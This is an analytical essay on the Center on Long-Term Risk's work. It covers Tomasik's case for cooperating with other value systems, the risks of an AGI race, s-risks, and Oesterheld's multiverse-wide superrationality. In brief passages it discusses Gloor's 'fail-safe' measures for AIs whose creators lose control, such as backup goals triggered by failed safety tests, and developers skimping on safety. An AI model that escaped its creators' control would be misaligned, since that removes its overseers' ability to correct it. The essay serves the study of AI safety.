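Suppose a race to AGI leads to 50% more suffering than a cautious approach, and a disaster raises the chance of a race from 50% to 60%. The disaster then raises expected suffering by 4%. In that case, a negative utilitarian should want to prevent natural pandemics and nuclear wars, but not engineered pandemics or attacks with nanotech weapons. If a race instead leads to twice as much suffering as a cautious approach, the increase is 6.7%, and preventing engineered pandemics becomes barely worthwhile too. The case for prevention is weaker if we count only disasters that kill over a billion people, because a larger share of those would kill everyone.

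Tomasik's new reason was therefore good, but it seems to support a narrower retreat than he announced. His original argument still implies that suffering reducers should prevent dangers that almost never kill everyone, such as natural pandemics.

### Was the retreat consistent with being nice?

Most people care intensely about whether humanity survives, so the note is a hard test of Tomasik's advice to help other value systems. He had already considered what to do if the argument about disasters came out the other way, in a section of the essay called "What if the conclusions flipped?" He wrote that suffering reducers should never support catastrophes, and should probably still oppose them when doing so takes very few resources, because too many other people care about preventing them. The section was still there after the essay's last update in December 2017.

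The retreat is mostly consistent with this. Declining to help is very different from sabotage, and the rule for being nice requires help only when the sacrifice is small. Someone who believes that her work against engineered pandemics would increase suffering sacrifices more than her time by doing it.

The two passages conflict over small favours. Suppose a colleague asks a suffering reducer to sign a letter calling for tighter control of dangerous pathogens. She should sign according to the older section, but not according to a literal reading of the note, where Tomasik writes that he doesn't support such efforts. The older section seems the better guide, because one signature will hardly change humanity's chances of survival, while her colleague will notice if she refuses.

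Disaster shelters show a similar tension. In *Differential Intellectual Progress*, also hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik uses them to show that education can harm suffering reducers like him, who he says "probably oppose" shelters. He supposes that the effort put into shelters is proportional to the number of supporters minus opponents. If education makes both groups a hundred times larger, 10 supporters and 1 opponent become 1,000 and 100, and the net effort grows from 9 to 900.

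But in his model, opponents cancel out supporters, which is the kind of waste that rivals should avoid according to the other essays. Ord's suggestion for charities on opposite sides of gun control would work here too. If the 100 opponents and 100 of the supporters all moved to a cause they shared, 900 people would still be working on shelters, and the shared cause would gain 200. Tomasik doesn't propose this, though he first published the essay three months after *Gains from Trade*.

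In the note, Tomasik instead suggests promoting suffering-focused ethics and researching how to reduce suffering in wild animals and the far future. Promoting suffering-focused ethics can be a form of the moral advocacy that Christiano had criticised as zero-sum. A suffering reducer who followed the note would leave a cause that nearly everyone shares for one that may compete with other people's values.

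In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers suffering and extinction together, partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase another. People with Tomasik's priorities still face the conflict he faced in 2015.

### The race to build AGI

Tomasik was more confident about AGI, because almost everyone has something to lose from a careless race to build it. He explains why in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, another essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site. He expected governments to take over the work, but thought they might fail to if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if private developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that protected them. So far companies, not governments, have built the leading systems. His worry still applies, since he thought a race among a dozen private developers could be worse than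 one between governments, with even less chance of compromise.

He mainly feared that competitors would skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning. In an invented example, two equally strong teams are trying to build the first AGI. A team's AGI has a 90% chance of being safe if the team is careful and a 60% chance if it hurries. If only one team hurries, its chance of finishing first rises from 50% to 80%. A team scores 100 if it wins with a safe AGI and 0 if either team wins with an unsafe one. The table shows how a team's expected score depends on how much it values a safe win by its rival.

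| Value of a safe win by the rival | Both careful | Only this team hurries | Only the rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| 50 | 67.5 | 57 | 42 | 45 |
| 100 | 90 | 66 | 66 | 60 |

In the first row, the teams are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 30 instead of 45. In the second row, a team prefers to be careful if it expects its rival to be careful too, so the teams only need to trust each other. In the last row, being careful is best whatever the rival does. This is why Tomasik lists moral tolerance among his remedies, alongside treaties and inspections. He writes that the race would be pointless if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won.

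Tomasik couldn't tell whether secrecy between teams racing to build AI was harmful overall. In a passage he must have written in 2014 or later, he discussed Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that competing teams won't share what they learn about controlling AI. He replied that they also won't share what they learn about making it more powerful, which would slow them all down.

Tomasik also acknowledged that the record of arms control looked poor. He quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 conclusion that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to make. John McGinnis thought that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. Against this, Tomasik mentions the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers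 from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. This view counts against copying nuclear treaties, which Tomasik had hoped to learn from, but much less against his wider aim of mutual restraint between rivals.

A friend warned Tomasik that writing about an AI race might help start one. Tomasik thought the risk was small, because films had already made the idea of super-powerful AI familiar, and governments can't regulate a technology they don't understand. Governments that started thinking about the problem decades early would also have time to negotiate before anyone fell far behind. If the friend was right, he suggested, people could promote international cooperation without explaining why. This wouldn't be lying, but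 it fits badly with the openness he recommends elsewhere.

He suspected that direct research on controlling AI, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, did more good per dollar than working for peace. He suggested international cooperation for donors who found such research too strange.

### Wisdom before technology

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had introduced the term "differential intellectual progress" for putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. For AI, this means work on safety should advance faster than work on making systems more capable. In the essay he named after the idea, Tomasik wrote that he would replace "risk" with "suffering", and he extended the idea to society as a whole. He wanted philosophy, social science and political institutions to mature before anyone built AGI.

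To show why, he imagines people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they are about to build AGI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but would still have lacked centuries of accumulated experience. If AGI arrives when the world reaches a certain level of wealth, we need to know whether fast or slow growth would make the world wiser by that point, which we can't determine just by observing that richer societies tend to be wiser.

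Tomasik leaned towards slower economic growth, but Shulman gave him reasons for doubt. Rising incomes go with more liberal values, stable democracy and peace. Progress in AI may also depend only loosely on the rest of the economy, so if slower growth led to wars and arms races, it could bring AGI sooner. Tomasik concluded that the effect of economic growth was unclear. He was more confident about computer hardware, and thought that speeding up its development was probably harmful, partly because cheaper computing lets more groups join an AI race. He also opposed advancing artificial consciousness until society was kinder, and gave the example of violent video games that use conscious enemies as a selling point.

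Slowing down is risky if only the more thoughtful people do it, because the others will then build AGI first. Tomasik considered a case where the United States slows its technological development and China, which he thought cared less about animal welfare, does not. He guessed that the harm would be very small compared with the benefit of slower technology worldwide, since most civilian technology crosses borders and the United States tends to set the pace in weapons.

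Wisdom can also help one side defeat another. Tomasik imagines two Stone Age tribes, one that wants to leave the land untouched and one that wants to develop it. While neither knows how to develop the land, the first tribe gets its way by default. If both become wiser, the first tribe may lose. He thinks the example is somewhat misleading, because wiser tribes could also agree on modest development with protection for nature. Suffering reducers are in a similar position to the first tribe. The stars are empty now, and any progress that brings them within reach can leave suffering reducers worse off unless it also leads to a bargain.

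Tomasik offered these ideas mainly to get readers to consider the side effects of choices they already faced, rather than as highly efficient charities. One such choice was whether to encourage a cousin to study physics and philosophy or electrical engineering. He slightly favoured physics and philosophy.

### What a year of work might prevent

In January 2014, Tomasik tried to quantify how much promoting cooperation matters. His essay *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation*, hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, is a Fermi estimate, a rough answer built by multiplying simple guesses. It considers a single scenario in which nations compete to build strong AI and persuasion leads them to compromise instead. Tomasik set each guess lower than he thought likely. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

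| Step | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives dangers other than AI for a few centuries | 40% | 0.4 |
| It develops strong AI in that time | 20% | 0.08 |
| The AI takes on human values | 5% | 0.004 |
| Those values last indefinitely | 5% | 0.0002 |
| Nations would otherwise compete to build it first | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Enough work could turn competition into compromise | 10% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
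| One person-year as a share of that work | 1 in 10 billion | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Reduction in suffering from a compromise | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The nations' values would have stayed different | 10% | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Allowance for efforts that backfire | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |

"Enough work" means that one in every hundred working adults, or about 50 million people, promotes cooperation for 200 years, for a total of 10 billion person-years. The reduction of 1 in 1,000 comes from an example with two equally strong superpowers, one of which cares slightly more about suffering. Suffering would total $X$ if that one won and $1.02X$ if its rival won, so the expected amount is $1.01X$. Tomasik supposes that a compromise would lower this to $1.009X$.

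A person-year of work therefore prevents 6 × 10⁻²¹ of future suffering. To find out how much suffering that is, he starts from Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10⁴⁸ years of human-like experience. He assumes that only one part in 100,000 of this is painful, and that a future on this scale has a probability of 10⁻⁸. He then applies a discount of 10⁻¹⁰, because it seems incredible that we should happen to be among the few people who can influence so many lives:

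$$10^{48}\times10^{-5}\times10^{-8}\times10^{-10}=10^{25}.$$

Multiplying the two results gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work, or 30 years per hour. If hiring someone costs $150,000 a year, each dollar prevents about 150 days of suffering.

Tomasik warned that his inputs were "noisy and arbitrary". He showed that changing the final discount from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ would multiply the answer by 100,000, to 6 billion years of suffering. Estimating the other inputs more carefully could not make up for that much uncertainty. His 20% probability for strong AI matters far less, since raising it to 80% would increase the answer only to 240,000 years.

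The allowance for efforts that backfire determines whether the estimate is positive or negative. Tomasik supposes that work on cooperation has a 65% chance of helping and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, for instance by upsetting a stable nuclear balance, which leaves a difference of 0.3. At 51% and 49%, a year of work would prevent only 4,000 years of suffering, and at 45% and 55% it would cause 20,000. Because a cautious estimate of activists' net effect might well be negative, which a probability can't be, 60,000 years isn't really a lower bound.

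The estimate also leaves out the effects of cooperation in other scenarios. It implies that all 10 billion person-years of work would reduce future suffering by 6 parts in 100 billion. But peace also makes humanity more likely to survive and settle space. If the work increased that chance by a larger proportion than 6 parts in 100 billion, a negative utilitarian would expect it to cause more suffering than it prevented. The comparison is a little unfair, since Tomasik deliberately made the benefit small. Still, it shows that his conclusion depends on how the rest of the future turns out, and he says that most of the effect probably comes from the scenarios he ignored.

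He relied more on arguments without numbers. Cooperation gives people more time to think before they make permanent decisions, and it leaves later generations better able to handle unforeseen dangers. He also counted promoting cooperation as a way of being nice. Almost everyone wants peace, so suffering reducers who work for it may earn favours from people with other values.

The discount also raises the question of whether to work on the distant future at all. Suppose humanity will either last a few centuries or last billions of years, with $N$ times as much experience at stake. If the long future is also $N$ times less probable, working on either has an expected value of 1. Tomasik, partly inspired by MacAskill, proposes starting with the long future and continuing to study the question. If people learn halfway through the short future that it is the only one, they can switch and still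 get a value of 0.5. If the long future is real, they carry on. The strategy's expected value is about 1.5. This assumes that people learn the truth in time, and that altruists who have spent generations on one cause are willing to leave it.

### The papers of 2016

By 2016 the institute called what it feared most suffering risks, or s-risks. Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), define these as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. They contrast s-risks with existential risks, which threaten to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its potential. A future with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones would be a success by most people's standards, but creating those unhappy beings would still be a disaster far larger than any in history.

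Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risks to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A few futures are wonderful, many are mixed, and some are full of suffering. Whether someone should want more tickets depends on how much happiness she thinks it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If she thinks it takes 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, she should want more tickets only if she expects the future to contain more than 100 times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists expect a million times as much, an estimate the two consider far too high.

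They advise people with suffering-focused values to ensure that as few tickets as possible contain terrible surprises, instead of spending everything on buying more, and to "cooperate closely with extinction risk reducers". In their conclusion, they ask everyone who works on s-risks to compromise with people who want humanity to have a cosmic future, and not to fight efforts to ensure humanity's survival. They recognise that some readers may find it unacceptable to put anything above s-risks.

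The outlook is more favourable to preventing disasters than Tomasik's note of the previous year. A footnote says that making the world more stable, "perhaps even including efforts to reduce global catastrophic risk", plausibly improves both humanity's chance of survival and the future that follows. This is close to Tomasik's original argument from 2013. The outlook also echoes his suspicion that shelters would lead to worse futures. The text on the site dates from August 2019, so the footnote may have read differently in 2016.

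A few months earlier, Gloor (2016) had applied similar thinking to AI in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report whose central idea he credits to Tomasik. Gloor proposed "fail-safe" measures, which would make an AI cause less suffering if its creators lost control of it, while most people working on AI safety were trying to get everything right. For example, the creators could give the AI a simple backup goal that took over if the main one failed a safety test. Researchers could also test early systems on goals that would do little harm if a system unexpectedly became very powerful.

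Gloor calls such measures "positive or at worst 'unobjectionable'" by the standards of virtually all other value systems. This makes them attractive in a compromise, since suffering reducers can pursue their main aim without working against anyone. But some proposals may not meet that standard. Someone who would rather have a flawed utopia than none, for example, could object to a backup goal that took over too easily. Gloor acknowledges part of this problem, saying it would be difficult to choose safety tests that people with different values could all accept.

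The plan he suggests includes promoting the idea of gains from cooperation and funding whichever AI project has the best values or the best approach to working with others. His list of dangerous outcomes includes a perfectly controlled AI that maximises happiness and ignores rival values. Such an AI would avoid suffering, other things being equal, but might still allow a great deal of it to build happy minds faster.

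In a footnote, Gloor guesses that such an AI would have to give up at most 15% of the happiness it could create to prevent most of the suffering it would otherwise cause as a by-product. He calls this loss "not very high", but a risk-neutral classical utilitarian might disagree. If the suffering reducers had only a 10% chance of winning a fight, she would do better to fight than to give up 15%. To prefer a compromise, she would have to care about suffering for its own sake, or bargain for less complete safeguards that give up less happiness.

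Gloor also saw a drawback in easily satisfied agents, which Tomasik had considered good partners for a compromise. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips has little room for anything else, but one that only wants to protect a single paperclip can spend the rest of its resources on simulations and research that may involve suffering. Gloor therefore suggested steering away from such AIs, though he added that they might be easier to bargain with.

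The institute seems to have become slightly more cautious about these proposals within weeks. In the report's subtitle, fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention", while the Center on Long-Term Risk's web page *Suffering-Focused AI Safety* (2016), last updated in July, is only "in favor of" them. Sotala and Gloor (2017) later took the discussion of s-risks into an academic journal with *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, and *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* develops Gloor's proposal as an addition to other work on AI safety.

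Gloor says the institute was slow to consider fail-safe measures because it spent too long asking whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for suffering reducers. He came to think it was better to divide a broad cause into parts and look for the ones worth supporting. Tomasik could have treated extinction risks the same way in 2015, by continuing to support work on natural pandemics and nuclear war while leaving engineered pandemics to others.

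## From being nice on Earth to cooperation across the multiverse

Every deal in Tomasik's essays needs some kind of contact between the parties. Even his factions in separate galaxies send each other delegates and signals, though a single round of talks would take 110 million years. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, which the institute published in August 2017, Oesterheld argued that people can cooperate with agents they will never meet, hear from or observe.

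In Oesterheld's opening example, a suffering reducer lives in a world with hardly any suffering left. She can reduce it a little further, which is worth 1 point to her, or help build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 points to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world that is already full of interesting things, but also of wars, loneliness and blood sports. She could relieve much of that suffering while giving up little of what she values. Neither agent will ever learn what the other did. Oesterheld thinks that if they reason alike, each should help the other's cause, because one agent's decision to help is evidence that the other will decide the same way.

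He calls this multiverse-wide superrationality. "Multiverse" here includes a single universe big enough to hold many civilisations that can't reach each other.

### Cooperating with people who think alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the word "superrationality" in 1983 for the idea that we should cooperate with people who reason as we do, because their choice will match ours. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people receive the same letter and each must reply C or D without talking to the others. Replying C gives every other player $2, and replying D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by replying D. But each player gets only $5 if all 20 reply D, compared with 19 × $2 = $38 if they all reply C.

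Now suppose the other 19 players are exact copies of her, sitting in identical rooms. They will write whatever she writes, so she will get 38 dollars if she writes C and 5 if she doesn't, and C looks like the better answer. Her choice is evidence of what the copies are writing, though it doesn't cause them to write it. It is weaker evidence about people who are less like her, but it may still count.

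Few people seem to reason this way. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. Some of the six had other motives, including one who didn't want to look bad when Hofstadter published the results.

Knowing more about the other players can also prevent cooperation. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker whose predictions are nearly always right tells each player what the others will choose. A player's own choice then gives her almost no new evidence about theirs, so she has no reason to answer C. On Earth we usually know a good deal about how other people make decisions. This is one reason Oesterheld expects superrationality to matter little between humans and looks for its applications in places we can't observe.

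### The argument step by step

Applied to the multiverse, the argument has five premises:

1. Many agents beyond our reach think about choices like this one in much the same way as we do.
2. Their choices correlate with ours, so if we help other value systems, it is more likely that they do too.
3. Such a correlation is a reason to act, even though our choice has no effect on theirs.
4. Some of these agents want different things from us and care about what happens here, and we care about what happens where they are.
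5. We or our successors can estimate what they want well enough to help them with little sacrifice.

If all five are true, people who help other value systems can expect to do better by their own values than people who don't.

Several theories in physics imply that distant agents exist. Space may be infinite, and in 2003 the physicist Max Tegmark called this the simplest and most popular model. According to the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches. In informal polls cited by Oesterheld, 10% to 50% of physicists supported this interpretation. He adds that someone who thinks a large universe is only 50% likely should still plan mainly for that case, since her decision matters far more if many other agents are making it too. An infinite universe would create a problem, because it is hard to say how one act can improve a total that is already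 infinite. Oesterheld expects a solution to leave most ordinary conclusions unchanged.

Oesterheld argues that people who reason alike can still want different things, because decision theory is about how to pursue goals, whatever those goals are. If they all wanted the same things, there would be hardly anybody to trade with. Twenty sadists could play Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars, and they would have the same reason to cooperate. He also points to Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the online forum LessWrong. Both think decisions should depend on more than what our actions cause, but their values differ significantly.

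Cooperation across the multiverse leaves out some value systems because nobody here can do anything for them. Oesterheld imagines a species called the Namuhs, who reason about cooperation just as we do but care only about other Namuhs, and who couldn't exist under our laws of physics. We also can't do anything for an egoist on an unreachable planet who cares only about her own life, even though Tomasik thought egoists would be among the easiest partners to satisfy, since a single immortal copy might be enough.

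Estimating what the rest want is harder. Oesterheld suggests studying how evolution and culture shape values and starting with what humans want for distant people. He cites a study in which participants imagined how changes such as legalising marijuana would affect society in 2050. They supported a change mainly if they thought it would make people more caring and moral. He treats this result as an illustration because such findings often fail to replicate.

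Many people told Oesterheld that, since we know so little about how common other values are, we should just pursue our own. He answers that we don't know how common our own values are either, and that even on Earth many others are about as widespread. This is a fair reply to someone who assumes that her own values are typical, but it doesn't tell her what to do instead. For that, Oesterheld proposes taking actions that would help many value systems at once, and leaving the details to later generations or AI systems that know more.

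### Can a correlation be a reason?

The most disputed premise is that a correlation can guide a choice when there is no causal link. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the problem, someone can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes, since her choice cannot change what is in the closed one. Evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what we should expect to happen given that we take it, recommends taking only the closed box.

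Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30% would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20% only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. A causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes, would also reject cooperation with distant agents, because she gives something up by helping them and can't affect what they do.

One common objection is that correlations are often bad guides to action. Suppose a gene makes people like chewing gum and gives them fatal throat abscesses. Gum-chewers then die of abscesses far more often than other people. But among carriers of the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't, so chewing gum protects them. Someone who gave up gum because of the overall correlation would be making a mistake.

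Oesterheld answers that several decision theories take account of shared reasoning but not of a shared gene, so they recommend both chewing gum and cooperating. He adds that even evidential decision theory may recommend chewing gum, because the gene presumably works through a craving. A woman who has read the study and reasons her way to a decision would then learn nothing about her genes from that decision.

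No experiment can settle the dispute. If someone cooperates with an exact copy of herself and wins money, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway, and that she would have won more by defecting.

Oesterheld also has a weaker version for causal decision theorists. They can commit themselves now to cooperating with copies that come into existence later, because the commitment will cause the copies to cooperate. If the Everett interpretation is right, such copies appear all the time. But the weaker version doesn't cover agents who already exist elsewhere. Oesterheld suggests that even people who favour causal decision theory should give his argument some weight, unless they are completely certain of the theory. Someone who is certain of it has no reason to accept the full proposal, however many civilisations there are.

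### From one rival to many

The Emacs and Vi clubs can show how strong the correlation has to be. A club that helps with the fair gives up 10 points and gives its rival 12.5. Suppose there will be only one fair, so neither club can reward or punish the other later. Let $p$ be the chance that the Vi club helps if the Emacs club does, and $q$ the chance that it helps if the Emacs club doesn't. The Emacs club can expect $12.5p-2.5$ points from helping and $12.5q+7.5$ from working on its own booth, so it should help if

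$$p-q>\frac{10}{12.5}=0.8.$$

The threshold is the same number as for repeated fairs, but it now applies to how much one club's choice reveals about the other's, not to the chance of another fair. If the Vi club is equally likely to match either choice, the Emacs club has to be more than 90% sure of a match to justify helping. Oesterheld derives the same rule in general form, with an example in which the other agent is 80% likely to match. At that probability, $p-q$ is 0.6, and the Emacs club should help only if the Vi club's help is worth more than 16.7 points to it.

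When more groups are involved, cooperation can be worthwhile even if their choices are less strongly correlated. Suppose fairs take place on many planets, with one club making this choice on each, and all supporters care about signups everywhere. If $n$ distant Vi clubs are each a little more likely to help when our Emacs club helps, the small increases add up, so each probability needs to rise by only $0.8/n$ for our help to be worthwhile.

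This is too generous because it ignores the other Emacs clubs. If they also reason like ours, our decision to help Vi is evidence that they will too, and each time one does, Emacs loses 10 points. With $n$ distant clubs on each side and equally strong correlations, the increase must exceed $4/n$.

| Distant clubs on each side | Increase needed if only Vi clubs correlate | Increase needed if both kinds correlate equally |
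|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Impossible |
| 10 | 8% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 0.00008% | 0.0004% |

The bar still falls towards zero. But if other Emacs clubs resemble ours more closely than Vi clubs do, numbers may not help. Let $a$ be the increase in each Vi club's chance of helping and $b$ the increase in each distant Emacs club's. Our club should help only if

$$12.5\,n\,a>10+10\,n\,b,$$

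which is impossible for any $n$ unless $a$ is more than 0.8 times $b$. So the original threshold returns as a ratio. People who share our values may well be more likely to share our way of thinking, in which case even a billion planets wouldn't make this favour worthwhile. A favour that took only 1 point and gave 12.5 would need a ratio of just 0.08, so Tomasik's advice to stick to small sacrifices is useful here as well.

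Oesterheld recognises that correlations might be strongest among agents with the same values. He leaves the question to further research but doubts that the effect is large enough to matter much. In his more optimistic example, 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all, but a billion others do, and our cooperation makes each of these 1% more likely to cooperate. We can then expect 10 million more cooperators. If the billion agents decide mostly independently, a great many more of them will almost certainly cooperate, so he distinguishes this from a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

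In his formal example, all the agents' choices match perfectly, and each agent can either produce some benefit for its own values or give a benefit to $k$ others chosen at random. Cooperation is better if the $k$ benefits add up to more than the benefit the agent could produce for its own values, no matter how many agents there are. An agent in this position should give its own values no priority.

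### What changes without contact

| | Tomasik's essays | Oesterheld's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rivals meet, or at least exchange signals | Unnecessary |
| Visibility | Most reasons to help depend on others noticing | Irrelevant |
| Enforcement | Withdrawing help, damaging reputations, inspections | None |
| Reciprocity | Stop helping those who don't cooperate | Help like-minded reasoners even if they can never repay |
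| Weighting of values | By chance of winning a fight | By equal gains, perhaps adjusted for resources |

Tomasik's case for being nice was weakest when cheating would go unseen, so he had little to say to a grant-giver who could be certain that nobody would ever catch her marking down good applications. Oesterheld can tell her that if she cheats, she should expect like-minded agents elsewhere to cheat against her values too. Pretending to cooperate is useless for the same reason, because an agent who only talks about compromise, or who spends her time looking for loopholes, has evidence that distant agents are doing the same. However, this gives her a reason to be fair only to value systems that have like-minded supporters elsewhere.

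Oesterheld illustrates the lack of reciprocity with a long line of players. Each can give 5 dollars to the next player or keep 2 dollars for herself. Nobody can repay the person who helped her, so Tomasik's advice to stop helping defectors would have no effect. But a player who doesn't know her position probably comes just after someone like her, and if she gives, that person probably gives too. She can then expect 5 dollars instead of 2.

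The reasoning fails if the players know their positions. The first player comes after nobody, so no one can give her anything and she keeps the 2 dollars. The second player can foresee this and does the same, as does every later player. Oesterheld's remedy is "updatelessness", which means acting as one would have committed to act before learning one's position.

Oesterheld applies this to a powerful civilisation that meets a primitive one and could easily destroy it for its resources. Tomasik's rule favours powerful value systems, so under it a group with nothing to offer would have a weak claim to kindness. Oesterheld argues that the strong civilisation has good reason to spare the weak one, because it may itself be the weaker side in another encounter.

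Oesterheld does allow an agent to refuse to help those who don't cooperate superrationally, since this gives no other superrational agent a reason to exclude it. Those who can be left out include animals, young children and probably most philosophers. He says he cares about their welfare anyway, but within the compromise they count only if participating agents care about them. Wild animals were in the same position in Tomasik's bargain, where they got only what their advocates could win for them.

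The new argument adds less on Earth than it might seem to. In his section of *Reasons to Be Nice*, on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site, Oesterheld asks whether saving a stranger from drowning makes it more likely that others would save the rescuer. He thinks it probably doesn't, because most people don't make such decisions by thinking about superrationality. If the rescuer has a superrational reason to be nice to the Vi club down the road, it is that there are Vi supporters elsewhere who think as she does.

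### How the paper weighs values

Oesterheld wants all the cooperating agents to maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values, with no bias towards their own. If each agent favoured her own values even slightly, she would refuse to give up 10 points so that someone else could gain 10.1. The agents would then miss exchanges that leave everyone better off in the long run.

Equal weights can make someone worse off than no compromise at all. If a millionaire's and a beggar's wishes counted equally, the millionaire would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld therefore proposes setting the weights so that everyone can expect the same gain from the compromise.

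In Tomasik's contest between ecologists with an 80% chance of winning and welfarists with a 20% chance, this rule gives the welfarists 30.6 points and the ecologists 90.6, so each side gains 10.6 over fighting. The Nash solution gave them 33.3 and 88.9. Maximizing a weighted sum of the two scores produces the equal-gains result if each welfarist point counts for about 0.61 of an ecologist point. Oesterheld's method therefore leaves the welfarists better off than fighting, whereas Tomasik's proposal to blend values in proportion to power would leave them worse off.

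Power still matters because an agent with more resources can get more without compromising. Oesterheld goes further and suggests that the gains from compromise should probably be proportional to the resources behind each value system. He acknowledges that under a compromise, a billionaire's interests would normally count for orders of magnitude more than a beggar's, which most people would consider unethical.

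The kind of power involved has changed. In Tomasik's race to AGI, the winner takes everything, so power is the chance of winning. Distant civilisations aren't competing for the same stars, so each one's power is what it already controls. A value system also has more power if more agents share it. If suffering-focused views are as rare elsewhere as they are on Earth, they will have little weight in the multiverse too.

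Updatelessness may make equal weights attractive after all, because an updateless agent decides as if she didn't yet know whether she would be a millionaire or a beggar. Oesterheld doesn't settle on an exact formula.

When participants are unequal, there may be no set of weights that reliably benefits them all. In one of Oesterheld's examples, three people who can't communicate own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake. One likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, another likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and the third likes both equally. They could redistribute the cake so that their scores rise from 3, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2. But maximising a weighted sum means giving all of each flavour to whoever gets the most weighted points from it. With two flavours and three people, somebody gets no cake unless two of them tie for a flavour. Oesterheld concedes that no weights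 reliably help everyone in this case.

He therefore also offers simple rules for people who can't formally describe even their own goals, and so will never have exact weights. If a resource is mildly useful to us but very valuable to another prominent value system, we should let it be used for that system's goals. We should prefer projects that many value systems support, and give extra attention to the value systems with the most at stake. When supporters and opponents of a cause are about equally strong, superrational agents on both sides should leave it alone. These rules require judgements about what other agents want, but they are much easier to follow than a formula, and less likely to go badly wrong if the theory behind the formula is mistaken.

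### Advice for people on Earth

Much of Oesterheld's advice is close to Tomasik's. Oesterheld wants people to promote ordinary cooperation between rivals on Earth, even if the rivals have never heard of superrationality. Suppose Emacs and Vi supporters are equally common in the multiverse. An outsider who accepts his argument should then count the Emacs club's points and the Vi club's points equally. The total is 20 if both clubs help with the fair, 17.5 if only one does and 15 if neither does, so she should encourage each club to help, even if she doesn't care about text editors.

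An Emacs club that accepted the argument would count the points in the same way, so it would help at a single fair whatever the Vi club did. But if the fairs were repeated and the Emacs club always helped, the Vi club could take advantage of it every year. Oesterheld therefore thinks the Emacs club might punish defection to some extent, which is similar to Tomasik's rule.

He also recommends moral pluralism, which means caring about a mix of things instead of following a single theory. He is mainly a utilitarian, but he expects most superrational agents to care about much more than welfare, so he thinks it would be good to persuade utilitarians to take other values into account.

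He argues for promoting moral reflection because many people would like others to act on carefully considered values. He would benefit too, since he isn't sure how much insect suffering should count. But he notes that some people favour reflection only because they expect their own side to win the argument, and that debate can push people further apart.

Oesterheld's advice on spreading values is less welcome for suffering reducers. If their civilisation already cares about suffering as much as the average one does, they shouldn't try to make it care more at the expense of nature or happiness. If they do, they should expect agents elsewhere who care less about suffering to push in the opposite direction. This argument resembles Christiano's objection to moral advocacy, and it conflicts with Tomasik's July 2015 note, which recommended promoting suffering-focused ethics. Oesterheld makes a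 partial exception for civilisations whose values are far from the average. A suffering reducer who believes humanity is unusually callous could invoke this exception, but she would need some evidence about other civilisations' values.

His priorities for AI also differ from the institute's earlier ones. He thinks the most valuable work may be making sure future AI systems reason correctly about decision theory, so that they can find the right compromise themselves. He still likes the fail-safe measures Gloor proposed in 2016, partly because many value systems agree on which outcomes are terrible, but he doesn't expect them to be a top priority.

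### Did the earlier essays prepare the way?

There is good evidence of personal influence. Oesterheld writes that he came up with the idea after a conversation with Gloor about decision theory and the multiverse, and that he discussed it extensively with Gloor, Shulman and Tomasik before writing the paper. He also thanks Caviola, whose discussion with Tomasik led to *Gains from Trade*. He refers readers to Tomasik's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* for ways outsiders can promote cooperation.

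The paper and the essays also share examples and advice. Oesterheld quotes a passage by Ord on cancelling opposed donations that Tomasik had already quoted in *Gains from Trade*. To show when compromise is pointless, he imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, much like the pair in Tomasik's footnote. Paperclip maximisers are a stock example in writing about AI, so this resemblance proves little by itself. Oesterheld's rule of helping other values when they gain much more than we lose is almost the same as Tomasik's rule for being nice.

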